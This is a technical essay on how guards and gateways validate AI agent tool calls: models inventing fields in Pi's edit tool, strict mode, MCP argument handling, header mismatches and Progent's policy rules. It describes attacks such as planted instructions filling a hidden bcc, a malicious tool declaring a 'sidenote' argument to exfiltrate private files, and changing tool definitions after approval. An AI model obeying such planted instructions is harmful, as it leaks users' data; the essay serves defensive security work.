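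With that promise, the rule would be most useful just after a tool update. OpenAI's strict mode requires the model to fill in every declared field, so developers usually let it write `null` in the optional ones. If an e-mail tool adds an optional `bcc` field, every call will contain it, even when nobody wants a hidden copy. A guard that refuses all unrecognised fields would block every e-mail until somebody wrote a rule for `bcc`. A guard using the empty-value rule would block only e-mails with a hidden recipient.

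## Coding agents: models that invent fields

A field that a model makes up has no definition anywhere, unlike a field from a tool update, which has one even if the guard's operator has not read it yet. In *Better Models*, Ronacher (2026) investigated why Anthropic's Claude models added such fields while editing files through Pi, a coding agent that Ronacher works on. The malformed calls came from Claude Opus 4.8, then among Anthropic's strongest models, rather than from small models, where they would not have been surprising. Older Claude models did not make the mistake.

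### The extra keys in Pi's edit tool

Pi's edit tool replaces passages of text in a file. A call contains the file's path and a list named `edits`, and each entry in the list has two fields, `oldText` and `newText`. Pi checks the call against this schema before it changes the file. This call has one field too many:

```json
{
  "path": "greeting.py",
  "edits": [
    {
      "oldText": "Hello",
      "newText": "Good morning",
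      "requireUnique": true
    }
  ]
}
```

The schema does not mention `requireUnique`, so Pi refuses the call and returns an error, and the model usually tries again.

Ronacher saw many different invented names, including `type`, `id`, `matchCase`, `in_file`, `notes`, `cost` and an empty second pair of fields, `oldText2` and `newText2`. They came after the two real fields in an entry. In the invalid calls that Ronacher inspected, the old and new text were correct to the byte, so Pi rejected edits that would have worked.

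Claude Sonnet 5 had the same fault as Opus 4.8. The OpenAI Codex models Ronacher tested did not, but he had no access to the newest one, version 5.6. He left out Anthropic's Fable because Anthropic's safety filters might have sent the requests to Opus without his knowing.

The fault appeared only in some longer sessions, after the model had read files, diagnosed a problem and composed an edit of several lines. A fresh request to edit a file never produced it. Ronacher could reproduce it only with transcripts from another user, Petr Baudis. When Ronacher continued Baudis's session, Opus 4.8 failed around 20% of the time. Removing the thinking blocks, in which the model writes out its reasoning, from the session's history halved the failure rate. With strict tool use switched on, the fault disappeared.

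The 20% figure comes from a session that Ronacher used because it showed the fault, so the average rate across all users is probably much lower. The figure also may not apply to the models Anthropic has released since, including Opus 5.5. But tests that send a tool single requests would have missed the fault.

### How constrained decoding rules out a key

A model writes a tool call as text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The schema is part of the text it receives beforehand. Unless some program enforces the schema, it is only "documentation", as Bölük (2026), in *The Minutiae of Tool-calling*, puts it. Strict tool use enforces it during the writing, with a method called constrained decoding:

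1. The developer marks the tool as strict and sets `additionalProperties` to `false`.
2. The provider's server compiles the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for what may come next at each point in the call.
3. As the model writes, the server keeps track of its position in the grammar.
4. The model gives every possible next token a probability, and the server rules out those that the grammar does not allow.
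5. The server picks the next token from the rest.

When the model finishes writing `newText` in Pi's edit tool, the entry already contains both declared fields. A comma at that point could only lead to an undeclared field, so the grammar allows only a closing brace, and the model cannot start writing `requireUnique`.

Anthropic's *Structured outputs* adds that fields come out in a fixed order, with required ones first. Such a grammar probably also prevents repeated field names, which JSON parsers handle inconsistently, because it doesn't allow a second `to` field. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* says the tool's name is also guaranteed to be valid. Models do get this wrong. *The unauthorized tool call problem* (2026) describes a model that called a function it hadn't been given, with made-up arguments, and the call ran.

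The grammar can become very large because each optional parameter roughly doubles part of it, to cover calls with and without that parameter. Anthropic therefore limits a request to 20 strict tools, which together may have up to 24 optional parameters and 16 parameters that accept more than one type. A request within those limits can still fail if the combined schemas are too complex or take more than 180 seconds to compile. An agent connected to several MCP servers can easily have more than 20 tools. Anthropic advises developers with too many to reserve strict mode for the tools where a violation causes real problems.

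This kind of grammar also enforces only part of a schema. It handles names and types, but Anthropic's version does not support a maximum value or length, so a payment tool's upper limit needs a separate check. According to a ticket on WordPress's development tracker, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all reject or strip such keywords. If a provider strips `maximum` from a schema, the model can write any amount and the call will still count as valid.

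Anthropic's *Strict tool use* tells developers that they no longer need to validate calls and retry. However, *Structured outputs* warns that a response may break the schema if it reaches the length limit or the model refuses the request, and that a value from a fixed list may come back capitalised differently. A guard that compares such values should therefore ignore capitalisation, or a forbidden option could get past it because one letter is in a different case.

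Constrained decoding can hide a model's intent from the guard, just as stripping unknown fields does. Suppose a model is about to add `dry_run` to a call to a payment tool that has no such field. The grammar blocks the name, the model closes the object, and the guard receives a valid live payment with no sign that the model meant a trial run. Without strict mode, the guard would have seen `dry_run` and could have refused the call. This hardly matters in Pi's case, since the extra fields look like noise. Developers should be more careful with tools whose actions can't be undone, and the best protection for those tools is to declare a real `dry_run` field that the grammar will allow.

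### Closing the schema and enforcing it

Pi offered strict sampling for its basic tools as an experiment in version 0.84.2. After Ronacher's post, version 0.86.0 made a form of it the default, which Pi's *Changelog* calls "strict-prefer". The name suggests that Pi uses strict mode where it can and samples normally where it can't.

Zed, a code editor with a built-in agent, took a simpler step to stop models from hallucinating parameters. In *assistant_tools*, Syvokon made it add `"additionalProperties": false` to every tool schema that omits the keyword. This reverses JSON Schema's default, which permits extra fields, but a tool's author can still explicitly ask for an open schema. However, the change closes only the outermost object. In a tool like Pi's, each entry in `edits`, where all the invented fields appeared, would stay open. The keyword also has little effect unless the provider constrains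 the output or a program checks the call, because otherwise it is only text for the model to read.

AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP02 Validate tool inputs and outputs*, part of Amazon's security guidance for agents, combines the two measures. It tells developers to set strict mode and close every schema, then validate each call again just before the tool runs. The second check covers what the first cannot, such as value ranges and relationships between fields. This is sound advice, but Amazon's own customers cannot always use strict mode. The guidance is written around Amazon Bedrock, which, according to Anthropic's documentation, offers strict mode for Claude only through an older integration that stops at Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Ronacher found the fault in newer models, so developers who use those models through Bedrock depend on the second check.

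### Why newer models might be worse

Ronacher observed that two newer models invented fields in one tool and older models did not. The cause can only be inferred, because Anthropic does not publish its training environments.

Ronacher's main hypothesis starts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Its source code is not public, but the installed program is partly readable, and Ronacher found that it tolerates many kinds of faulty call. It accepts several names for the same field, converts values to the right type, repairs broken characters and silently removes fields it does not know. It does not use strict mode, presumably because of the limits on complexity.

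Anthropic probably trains its models in Claude Code or something close to it, using reinforcement learning, which strengthens rewarded behaviour. If the client removes a stray field and the edit succeeds, the model gets the same reward as for a clean call, so training does almost nothing to discourage stray fields. This would be a form of protocol decay, in which a popular program tolerates faults that every stricter program then has to handle.

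Ronacher also suggests that the models have learned the format of Claude Code's edit tool too well. That tool takes a path, an old string, a new string and sometimes a fourth field, `replace_all`. A model trained on it may tend to add one more option at the end of an edit. Pi's schema has no such option, so the model makes up a plausible name each time. This would explain why the names vary so much.

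The second explanation does not require a tolerant client. A model could pick up the habit in a client that refused every malformed call, since `replace_all` is valid there. Stray fields should appear in all kinds of tools if tolerance causes them, but mostly in editing tools if the familiar shape does. Ronacher's evidence covers only an edit tool, so we can't tell from it which explanation is right.

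A rival explanation is that the format is hard to write. Claude models seem to write a simple argument as plain text, but a list of objects as JSON, in which every quotation mark and line break inside the text needs an escape code. Bölük compared five ways for a model to enter guesses at a five-digit door code. The plainest, in which the model used no tools and replied in emoji and digits, worked best. A smaller model, Luna, got out in only 7 of 10 games with a tool that packed each position and digit into a single number. Bölük concludes that reliability falls as a format becomes more nested, mixed and clever. Ronacher accepts part of this, noting that the extra keys appear just after the model has closed a long escaped string.

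But the format's difficulty does not explain why older models coped with it. Pi had even made the `edits` list the only accepted form in version 0.63.2 to improve reliability, because models were confusing it with a simpler form for single edits.

The tool's wording may also contribute. *How to Build a Harness*, a programming course that reproduces Pi's schema, shows that the description of `oldText` requires the text to be unique in the file. Models could have taken `unique` and `requireUnique` from that description, but not `cost` or `children`.

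A change in training most likely explains the difference between older and newer models, since both were given the same tool. It is much less certain that a forgiving client caused the difference. Anthropic could test this by training two copies of a model, one in a client that removes unknown fields and one in a client that rejects them.

### What refusing costs

Pi refuses a call that contains an invented field and lets the model retry, as the validator in Gecko does. Ronacher's figure allows a rough estimate of how many extra calls this takes. If each attempt fails independently with probability 0.2, an edit takes 1 / (1 − 0.2) = 1.25 attempts on average. A session with 100 successful edits would then include about 25 refused calls, and about one edit in 125 would fail three times in a row. At half the failure rate, there would be about 11 refused calls.

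Treating the attempts as independent is crude, because the error message should make the second more likely to succeed, while whatever in the session triggered the first mistake is still there and could cause another. Either way, the model has to write the whole edit again, often several hundred tokens, and the user pays for them and waits. This is irritating when the field meant nothing, but the expense and delay are bounded and no files are damaged. Escalating to a person would be worse, because they would have to judge a meaningless field in one edit out of five and would soon approve them all without reading.

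Silent stripping, as in Claude Code, avoids the retries, and it would have produced the right edit in the calls that Ronacher inspected. But not every invented field is safe to remove. If `in_file` named a different file from `path`, removing it could leave the agent editing the wrong file. Removing `forceMatchCount` could drop a condition that the edit was meant to meet. The model also gets no correction when fields are silently stripped, so it may repeat the mistake for the rest of the session.

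A guard can instead strip the field, run the call and note in the result that the tool has no such field. This corrects the model without a retry. It works well for a file edit, because the model can read the note and reverse the change if the field mattered. It doesn't work for a payment, because the money has already gone by the time the model reads the note. When an action is hard to undo, the guard should refuse the call before it runs.

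Bölük argues that clients have to repair common mistakes because models will keep making them, and some repairs carry little risk. For example, models sometimes give Pi a single edit where the schema requires a list, and since version 0.84.2 Pi has treated that edit as a list of one. This repair keeps every value the model wrote, whereas stripping an invented field discards its value.

When a guard refuses an action, the error it returns matters, as it did when Docker's filter returned the wrong one to glibc. AWS advises that errors give the category of the failure without exposing internal details. A guard can follow this advice and still name the undeclared field and list the permitted ones, because the model already has the schema.

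Another option is to give each model the editing tool it was trained on, which would probably reduce invented fields. Willison (2026), in *Better Models*, points out that OpenAI trains its models on a different editing tool, `apply_patch`, and asks whether clients such as Pi now need several edit tools. The guard's operator would then have to write and maintain rules for each tool.

### Innocent and hostile fields look the same

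The name of an undeclared field does not show where the field came from. Ronacher lists `notes` among the innocent inventions, but an attacker who can influence the model's text could choose the same name. An operator tired of refusals might keep an allowlist of names that models often invent. The list would never be complete, because the models produced so many different names, and it would show an attacker which ones to use.

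Counting failures does not separate innocent failures from hostile ones either. AWS recommends an alarm for a rise in validation failures, which may indicate an attack or a badly configured tool. But if 20 of a session's 100 calls fail innocently, one hostile field raises the count only to 21, too small a change to trigger any sensible alarm.

The alarm is much more useful in strict mode, where the provider prevents the model from writing undeclared fields. If the guard still finds one in a complete call, it can nearly rule out the model as the source. Most likely the guard's copy of the schema is out of date, or a program changed the call after the model wrote it. Both problems are worth investigating, and refusals should be rare enough for someone to look into each one. However, the operator has to know that strict mode was on, which is difficult when another company runs the agent.

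Strict mode prevents the model from adding an undeclared `bcc` field, whether by mistake or because of planted instructions. But if the e-mail tool declares `bcc`, planted instructions can make the model put an outsider's address there, and the call will still match the schema.

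## The Model Context Protocol: undeclared arguments and duplicated values

Pi's developers write both the edit tool's schema and the program that checks calls against it. An agent that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP) often gets its tool schemas from strangers, who can change them while the agent is running.

In MCP, a server is a program that publishes tools. The host is the application that contains the model, such as a chat program or a code editor, and it reaches each server through a component called a client. Model Context Protocol's *MCP TypeScript SDK* follows a question about weather alerts in Texas through these parts:

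1. The host sends the question to the model, along with the name, description and schema of every available tool.
2. The model writes a call to the tool `get-alerts`.
3. The client sends the call to the server as a `tools/call` request.
4. The server checks the arguments against its schema and runs the tool's code.
5. The server returns the result to the client.
6. The model reads the result and answers the user.

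The client has already fetched the list of tools with a `tools/list` request. A company that runs many agents may also put a gateway between the client and the server. The gateway receives every call, applies the company's rules and forwards those that pass, so it is a guard and the server is its recipient.

### What servers do with undeclared arguments

The Model Context Protocol specification requires servers to validate all tool inputs, but an undeclared `bcc` argument still passes validation if the tool's schema is open. The server's code then determines what happens to it.

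Tool authors still have to choose to close their schemas, but closing a complicated one became easier in July 2026, when MCP began to allow the full vocabulary of JSON Schema. *Improving tool-call reliability with JSON Schema 2020-12* (Caldeira, 2026) gives the example of a bank-transfer tool that accepts either an internal account or an international one. The schema describes the two forms separately and requires exactly one of them. It sets `unevaluatedProperties` to `false`, which forbids any field that the chosen form does not declare.

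Most developers leave validation to a software development kit (SDK), a library that handles the protocol for them. The official TypeScript SDK uses a library called Zod, which can keep unknown fields, strip them or reject the whole object. Bloomston (2025) reported in the SDK's repository that the SDK silently ignored unknown arguments. In a test, a tool that declared two optional arguments, `userName` and `itemCount`, received `username` and `itemcount` and ran as if the caller had sent nothing. A payment tool with an optional `dry_run` argument would make a real payment if the model wrote `dryRun`.

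Bloomston proposed a `strict` option that would refuse such calls. It was off by default so that existing servers would keep working, and the draft documentation recommended leniency in production. A reviewer, ochafik, doubted that advice and was "struggling to imagine a valid use case" for forward compatibility there. The doubt seems justified, because an MCP client learns a tool's arguments from the server it is about to call and so should rarely send one that the server is too old to know. The main exceptions are a client with an outdated list and a service running old and new servers side by side during an update.

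Version 2 of the kit largely removes the need for a special option. According to Model Context Protocol's *Schema libraries*, authors should now pass a complete schema object instead of a bare list of fields. This lets them make the object strict in Zod itself. However, the examples in the protocol's guide to the kit use Zod's ordinary object, which strips unknown fields by default, and many authors will copy those examples.

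The kit's developers also debated how to handle unknown fields outside the arguments, in the protocol messages themselves. In *Make zod types strip instead of passthrough*, ihrpr (2025) argued that keeping every field hid programmers' typing errors, while refusing unknown fields broke communication with servers that had added their own, and that stripping unknown fields would avoid both problems. A reviewer warned that stripping the general part of a request would remove the parameters that a particular request needs.

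*Remove loose/passthrough types not allowed/defined by MCP spec + Task types* (KKonstantinov, 2025) later made the kit strip most fields that the specification does not define. The kit had previously accepted them all. The maintainer felixweinberger objected to an earlier draft because the specification deliberately leaves some types open, including a request's parameters, to allow unofficial extensions. The version that entered the official repository on 9 December 2025 kept those parameters open, so whether the kit keeps an unknown field depends on where in the message it appears.

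Stripping extra fields from a tool definition is reasonable, since an extra field might hold a version number that older clients don't need. The same reasoning does not apply to arguments, because ignoring an argument can change the action.

Other kits behave differently, and so can two servers built with the same kit. Model Context Protocol's *Support for MCP server features* describes two ways to add a tool with the Go kit. One generates a schema from the tool's code and validates each call against it, and the other leaves validation to the tool's author. In a prototype of the kit, a test by the Go project checks that the generated schema is closed, meaning that it doesn't allow undeclared arguments. The official PHP kit leaves generated schemas open, according to Srclight's *ironmcp / core*, so an undeclared argument passes validation and the kit then drops it.

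Srclight's *ironmcp* says that most MCP kits silently drop undeclared arguments, and warns that one wrong letter in an argument's name can make a search return "a genuine answer to a question nobody asked". The free add-on makes the server refuse the call, name the unknown argument and report that nothing was executed, so the model can retry without repeating an action. It also closes the server's published schema to undeclared arguments, so the model can see the rule before it writes the call.

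A server should send such a refusal as the result of the tool call. The Model Context Protocol proposal behind this rule explains that clients used to catch validation failures as protocol errors, so the model never saw them.

### Extra arguments from the client

The client can also add fields to a call after the model has written it. *Question about the behavior of MCP Client Tool (HTTP Streaming)*, a thread on the forum of n8n, an automation service, describes a support-ticket tool with three arguments. n8n's agent sent those three and four more: `sessionId`, `action`, `toolCallId` and `chatInput`. The call failed because the server used FastMCP, a Python framework that rejects undeclared arguments. Changing the agent's instructions did not help, and another participant said that n8n had no setting to turn off the extra fields.

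The user solved the problem by declaring all four fields in the tool. Others installed a patch that removes every undeclared argument before FastMCP checks the call. The patch gets n8n's calls through, but it also makes a strict server strip any unknown field, including a misspelled `dry_run`, so removing only the four known names is safer.

Judging by its name, `chatInput` holds what the user typed. A lenient server would have received this text with every call and raised no error, so the problem would have been easy to overlook. The strict server's error revealed the extra data but could not keep it private, because the server had to receive the call before refusing it. A gateway on the company's side of the network could have refused the call before the text left.

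For this reason, a gateway should not rely on the server to discard an unknown argument. The server might use the argument, or log it even if the tool's code never reads it. The gateway's operator can't learn how every server behaves by testing one, since another may use a different kit or a newer version.

The programs may even differ in which fields they recognise. According to the National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-27896 Detail*, the Go kit before version 1.3.1 accepted protocol field names with the wrong capitalisation, which could have let messages past a gateway that checked for exact names. GitHub Advisory Database's *MCP Go SDK Vulnerable to Improper Handling of Case Sensitivity* (2026) says the TypeScript and Python kits would have rejected the same messages. A gateway developer who tested against either of those kits would not have noticed the problem.

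Caldeira built a demonstration in which a gateway forwards bank transfers to two versions of a tool without checking them against the schema. One version is strict. The other has a lenient schema that allows extra fields and leaves its rules in the descriptions. With each version, the agent first tries to transfer $12,500 without the approval code that large transfers need. The strict server returns an error that names the missing field, and the agent adds the code and succeeds on the second attempt. The lenient server returns only "transfer rejected", and the agent stops. Neither version records an illegal transfer, because the bank's ledger has its own check.

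Caldeira recommends that servers keep checking arguments even if the gateway also checks them. The gateway could refuse every argument that the schema does not name, even if the schema permits them, and forward a newly written call containing only the values it has checked. The operator would then have to list exceptions for tools that accept arbitrary argument names on purpose, such as one that stores a customer's custom labels.

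### Harmful fields that the server declares

All these checks compare a call with the schema, so they fail if the schema is malicious. In 2025 lbeurerkellner, a researcher in agent security, showed that the publisher of a simple-looking tool could declare an argument named `sidenote` and word the tool's description so that a coding agent filled the argument with private files. Closing the schema would not have blocked the argument, because it was declared. Strict mode would not have helped either, because constrained decoding prevents the model from leaving out an argument that the schema makes mandatory.

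A guard can search the values for passwords and keys, but it may not recognise every kind of private text. A person who reviews the tool before the agent uses it can more reliably catch the problem by asking why a tool that adds two numbers needs a free-text note. lbeurerkellner recommends showing users the full descriptions the model receives. Many users will not read them, so in a company it makes more sense for the gateway's operator to review each tool once for everybody.

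Reviewing a tool's definition once is not enough, because a publisher can offer a useful tool, wait until people trust it and then change the definition. MCP clients fetch definitions while they run, so the change takes effect without users installing anything. Since July 2026, servers have to state how long a client may treat a list as fresh, and the specification's example is five minutes.

### Pinning a tool's definition

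The usual protection is to pin the definition, which means blocking the tool whenever its definition differs from the one somebody approved. MCP does not prescribe a method, but a gateway could work as follows:

1. The operator fetches the tool list with the same credentials that the agent will use.
2. A reviewer reads each tool's description and schema, and approves or rejects the tool.
3. The gateway computes a fingerprint of each approved definition, a short code that changes if any part of the definition changes, and stores both.
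4. Whenever the gateway fetches the list again, it computes new fingerprints and compares them with the stored ones.
5. If a fingerprint has changed, the gateway blocks the tool and shows the reviewer the difference.

The credentials matter because the specification lets a server offer different tools to users with different permissions. An administrator might review a list that the agent never receives. The gateway should also store each fingerprint under the server's address, since two servers may use the same name.

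The fingerprint has to cover the description as well as the schema, because both guide the model. A publisher could leave `sidenote` unchanged and alter only the text that explains what to put in it.

The gateway should not wait for a server to report a change. MCP has a notification for this, but the specification only recommends sending it, only subscribed clients receive it, and a dishonest server can withhold it. It is safer for the gateway to answer agents' `tools/list` requests from its stored copy. Agents then never see a new description before somebody has approved it, and the gateway treats any new argument in a call as undeclared.

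Reviewers can read some changes quickly, but a new free-text argument deserves the most attention because it can carry any content. Replacing a fixed list of options with free text is nearly as important, and so is reopening a closed schema. The gateway should not automatically approve changes to the wording, because a rewritten description may be the whole attack.

JSON Schema also lets an author replace part of a schema with a reference to another document. If that document is on the publisher's website, the publisher can change what the schema means without changing the text the gateway has pinned. Caldeira notes that programs must not follow outside references automatically. A gateway that pins definitions should go further and reject schemas that contain such references.

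Tools can also carry annotations, which are hints about their behaviour, such as whether a tool only reads data. A host may use this hint to approve read-only tools without asking the user. A dishonest publisher can label any tool read-only, and the specification requires clients to distrust annotations unless they trust the server.

Pinning the definition does not prevent changes to the code behind it. The postmark-mcp package began copying e-mails after a code change that probably would not have altered a fingerprint of its schema. The operator can also pin the version of a package that runs on the company's own machines, but cannot do this for a remote service, because its owner can replace the code at any time.

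A server can also collect data without declaring an argument for it. Since July 2026, it may respond to a call by asking for more information, such as the user's name on another service. The client then repeats the call with the answers in a field named `inputResponses`, next to `arguments` in the request. The tool's schema does not describe those answers, and a guard that checks only `arguments` will miss them. Until the gateway has rules for `inputResponses`, it should refuse such calls or hold them for a person to review.

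Every harmless update also blocks the tool until somebody reviews the change. This is tolerable for a few small tools, but a company with hundreds will face a steady stream of such updates, and its reviewers may start to approve them without reading them. The company could reduce the work by connecting its agents to fewer servers.

### Which values MCP copies into HTTP headers

A gateway cannot check arguments without reading the body of the request, which takes time. When MCP runs over HTTP, the client sends each message in its own web request, with the call as JSON in the body. Many companies' load balancers and firewalls can easily apply rules to HTTP headers, but would have to parse the JSON to find out which tool a request calls. The Model Context Protocol proposal SEP-2243 solved this by copying selected values from the body into headers, and the July 2026 version of the protocol adopted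 it. The Model Context Protocol specification defines four kinds of header:

| Header | Where the value comes from | When the client sends it |
|---|---|---|
| `MCP-Protocol-Version` | The version in the body's `_meta` field | With every request |
| `Mcp-Method` | The kind of request, such as `tools/call` | With every request |
| `Mcp-Name` | The name of the tool or prompt, or the address of the resource | With requests that use one of these |
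| `Mcp-Param-` plus a name | An argument that the server has chosen | With a tool call, if the argument has a value |

The server chooses an argument by adding the keyword `x-mcp-header` to it in the tool's schema, and clients must then copy the argument's value. The argument must hold text, a whole number or a true-or-false value, and it cannot be inside a list or a conditional part of the schema. If a tool's definition breaks these rules, the client must leave that tool out of its list but can still use the server's other tools.

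The same value appears twice in one request, once in the header and once in the body, much as a JSON object can repeat a name. If a gateway applies its rules to the header and the server acts on the body, a dishonest client can put an acceptable value in the header and a forbidden one in the body. Request smuggling exploits the same kind of difference in how two programs read a request.

The specification therefore requires every server that processes the body, including any program in between, to compare the two. A load balancer that reads only the headers does not have to. If the values differ or a required header is missing, the server must refuse the request with HTTP status 400 and a `HeaderMismatch` error (code -32020).

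### A matching call and a mismatching one

Suppose a company keeps its European and American orders in separate databases. A tool named `export_orders` takes a region and a month, and its schema marks `region` for copying. The gateway has a rule that this agent may export only European orders. Here is a call that follows the rule, without the client's details that a real request also carries in `_meta`:

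```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: export_orders
Mcp-Param-Region: eu
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28

{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28"
    },
    "name": "export_orders",
    "arguments": { "region": "eu", "month": "2026-09" }
  }
}
```

The gateway reads `export_orders` and `eu` in the headers and forwards the request. The server parses the body and finds the same version, method, tool and region, so it runs the export.

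Suppose a dishonest client leaves the headers alone but changes the region in the body to `us`. The gateway reads the same headers as before and forwards the request. The server finds `eu` in the header and `us` in the body, so it refuses the request. If it had skipped the comparison, the agent would have received American orders under a rule that allowed only European ones.

Mismatches can occur without malice. If a server marks another argument for copying into a header, a client with an older copy of the schema will not send the new header, and the server will refuse its calls. The specification advises the client to fetch the tool list again and retry with the right headers. Pinning complicates this because the new mark changes the tool's fingerprint, so a gateway that enforces the old definition will block the tool until a reviewer approves the change.

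Some unrecognised fields in these requests do not call for a refusal. An intermediary that does not recognise an `Mcp-Param-` header must forward it and otherwise ignore it. This rule is sensible because the header only copies an argument that is already in the request body. If the intermediary stripped the header, the server would find the value in the body without its copy and refuse a valid call.

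Servers could apply the comparison rules differently. When an argument is absent or `null`, the client must omit its header and the server must not expect one, but the specification's table of cases does not mention a request that has the header without the argument. One server might check every header against the body and refuse the call. Another might check only the arguments present, find no region to compare, and export orders from its default region after the gateway had approved `eu`. A company that relies on these headers should test this case on its own servers.

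### Why old protocol versions are a problem

Only the July 2026 version and later ones guarantee the comparison. A server that follows an older version has no reason to read `Mcp-Param-Region`, so it will act on the body whatever the header contains. A dishonest client could exploit this by asking for an older version and sending false headers.

Updating the servers does not automatically close this gap. According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, the standard HTTP component in version 2 of the TypeScript kit also serves 2025-format requests at the same address by default. The same server may therefore compare the headers of one request and ignore those of the next.

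The specification recommends that an intermediary with rules based on these headers first check `MCP-Protocol-Version` and reject the request if the version is too old or the header is missing. The client also supplies this header, and it may be wrong. A current server compares it with the version in the body, but an old server may not, so the operator still needs to know which versions the servers behind the gateway support.

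Rejecting older versions shuts out every client that has not been updated. A gateway could keep serving these clients by applying its rules to the parsed request body. That takes more work per call and brings back the risk that the gateway and the server parse the JSON differently, but the gateway no longer relies on a header that nobody compares with the body.

### What matching headers leave unchecked

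A match shows only that the client wrote the same value twice. If a model under an attacker's influence requests another customer's records, the client will copy that customer's identifier into the header, and the comparison will succeed. SEP-2243 therefore says that programs must not treat these values as trusted input for security decisions. For instance, they have to check a customer's identifier against the logged-in user's permissions.

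The approval code in Caldeira's demonstration has the same weakness. The schema published the code to make the example work, so a call could pass the check even if nobody had approved the transfer. Caldeira says that a real bank should verify the approval on the server.

The headers also omit most of the call. In the example, `month` appears only in the body. An undeclared argument can never have a header, because the schema has no entry for it that the server could mark. A gateway that reads only the headers will therefore not detect an invented `bcc`. To detect one, the gateway must parse the body, and it must then itself compare the headers with the body.

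The headers are still useful for sending calls to the right data centre or limiting how often an agent uses a tool. A gateway can also use `Mcp-Name` to block a tool, provided the server makes the comparison. Server developers should not mark passwords or personal details for copying, since intermediaries can read the headers and may log them.

### How the protocol announces extensions

MCP also grows through optional extensions. According to the Model Context Protocol list of changes for July 2026, clients and servers now name the extensions they support in the `extensions` field of their capability descriptions. The client sends its description with every request. The server sends its own in response to a `server/discover` request, which every server must support but clients need not use.

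A server can refuse a client that lacks something the server needs, and the July version includes an error for this, `MissingRequiredClientCapability` (code -32021). Since a client's capabilities include its extensions, a server can presumably use the error to require an extension. The list of changes has no equivalent for clients. A client can check what the server supports and avoid calling it, but it has no mark like the critical flag in X.509 that would make the server reject a request it only partly understands.

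A gateway between client and server can read the client's list of extensions in each request, without remembering an earlier handshake. It can remove any extension it does not recognise from the list before forwarding the request. The server then treats the client as lacking that extension, and either manages without it or returns the error. Removing an extension from the list is much safer than stripping an argument, because the list is an offer, like the options in TLS, and the action in the request stays the same. It could still remove a protection if the extension provided one.

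Letting an unknown extension through can open a route that the gateway does not check. For example, the official tasks extension lets a server start a long job and return a reference to it. The client can later send the job more input through a separate request, `tasks/update`. A gateway with rules only for `tools/call` would miss that input, just as Gatekeeper missed containers that users added through a separate address in Kubernetes. According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, however, an extension in the official Python kit may not redefine the core protocol's result types.

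Extensions describe what the protocol can do. They don't describe a tool's arguments, so a client has to check a payment tool's schema to find out whether the tool supports `dry_run`.

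## Progent and AgentCore Policy: rules that name only some arguments

A gateway that refuses undeclared arguments still has to check the declared ones, usually against rules that somebody has written. For example, a rule might let an agent e-mail only the accounts department. This rule restricts the recipient but leaves out the tool's other arguments. Progent, a research system, and AgentCore Policy, an Amazon product, both use rules like this. They block any tool that no rule allows, but they don't by default block arguments that the rules leave out.

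### How Progent matches a call

Progent sits between an agent and its tools. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, designed it to limit an agent to the calls its current task needs, so that instructions planted in an e-mail or a web page cannot make it do something else. Each rule either allows or forbids calls to one tool, and can have conditions on the arguments. Conditions can compare numbers, look for a value in a list or match text against a pattern. Here are two rules for an e-mail tool, in a simplified version of Progent's notation:

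```
allow  send_email when { to in ["accounts", "payroll"] }
forbid send_email when { body match "password" }
```

When the agent makes a call, Progent goes through these steps:

1. It selects the rules for that tool.
2. It sorts them by priority, if the author has set any, and puts forbid rules before allow rules of the same priority.
3. It takes the rules in order until it finds one whose conditions all hold.
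4. If that rule forbids the call, Progent blocks it. If the rule allows the call, Progent returns the call exactly as it was.
5. If no rule matches, Progent blocks the call.

Suppose the tool declares an optional `bcc` argument, and the agent writes an e-mail to `accounts` with an outsider's address in `bcc`. The forbid rule does not match because the body does not contain "password". The allow rule matches because its only condition is that the addressee is on the list. Progent returns the call with `bcc` still in it, and the tool sends the hidden copy.

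An allow rule that leaves out an argument therefore accepts any value for it. Shi and colleagues sometimes make this explicit, as in a rule that lets an agent send Slack messages to `alice` with `body=*`, where the asterisk stands for any text. The asterisk shows later readers that whoever wrote the rule left the argument unrestricted on purpose.

### What happens to an undeclared argument

Progent's formal model does not cover undeclared arguments. It treats a tool as a function with a fixed list of arguments, *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, and a call as a list of values for them, *v*₁ to *v*ₙ. To test a rule, Progent replaces each *p* in the conditions with the matching *v* and checks whether the result is true. If a call includes `bcc` but the tool does not declare it, there is no *p* for its value to replace.

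The software must still handle such a value somehow, but Shi and colleagues do not mention this case. They implemented the rules in JSON Schema, which allows undeclared fields unless the schema forbids them. If Progent's schemas do not forbid them, an undeclared `bcc` will pass, just like a declared one that no rule mentions.

The tool may still reject a call that includes an argument the rules don't name. When developers use Progent as a library, the tools can be ordinary Python functions with named parameters, as in the paper's sample code, and Python raises an error if a call includes any other argument. Progent can also run as a proxy in front of MCP servers, many of which accept undeclared arguments. Anyone using the proxy should send it a harmless call with a made-up argument and check what reaches the server.

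When Progent blocks a call, it can stop the agent, ask the user, or return a message to the model. The default message gives the reason and adds "Please try other tools or parameters". This is reasonable advice if the recipient was wrong, but risky if the guard blocked a payment over an unrecognised `dry_run`, since the model might drop the field and make a real payment.

### Rules written by a language model

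Writing rules by hand for every task would take too long, so Progent has a language model write them from the user's request and the tool definitions. As the agent learns more, the model proposes updates. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an e-mail from Alice. The initial rules allow only a search for that e-mail. In it, Alice asks for a summary on Slack, so the model proposes allowing the Slack tool as well.

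An attacker could try to manipulate these updates, so Progent checks whether each one would expand the set of allowed calls. It does this with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together. Progent automatically applies updates that only narrow the set, but a person, or a setting that a person chose, must approve any update that would expand it.

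A model that writes rules at the start of each task handles new fields better than rules written last year, because it receives the current tool definitions and can account for a `bcc` field that the publisher added last week. But the field is restricted only if the model writes a condition for it. The shortened prompt in the paper tells the model to restrict the parameters of relevant tools, but does not require a condition on every parameter.

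The solver does not close this gap, because it only compares one set of rules with another. If the e-mail tool gains a `bcc` field while the rules stay the same, the solver has no rule change to check, even though the agent can now send hidden copies.

### What Progent's tests measured

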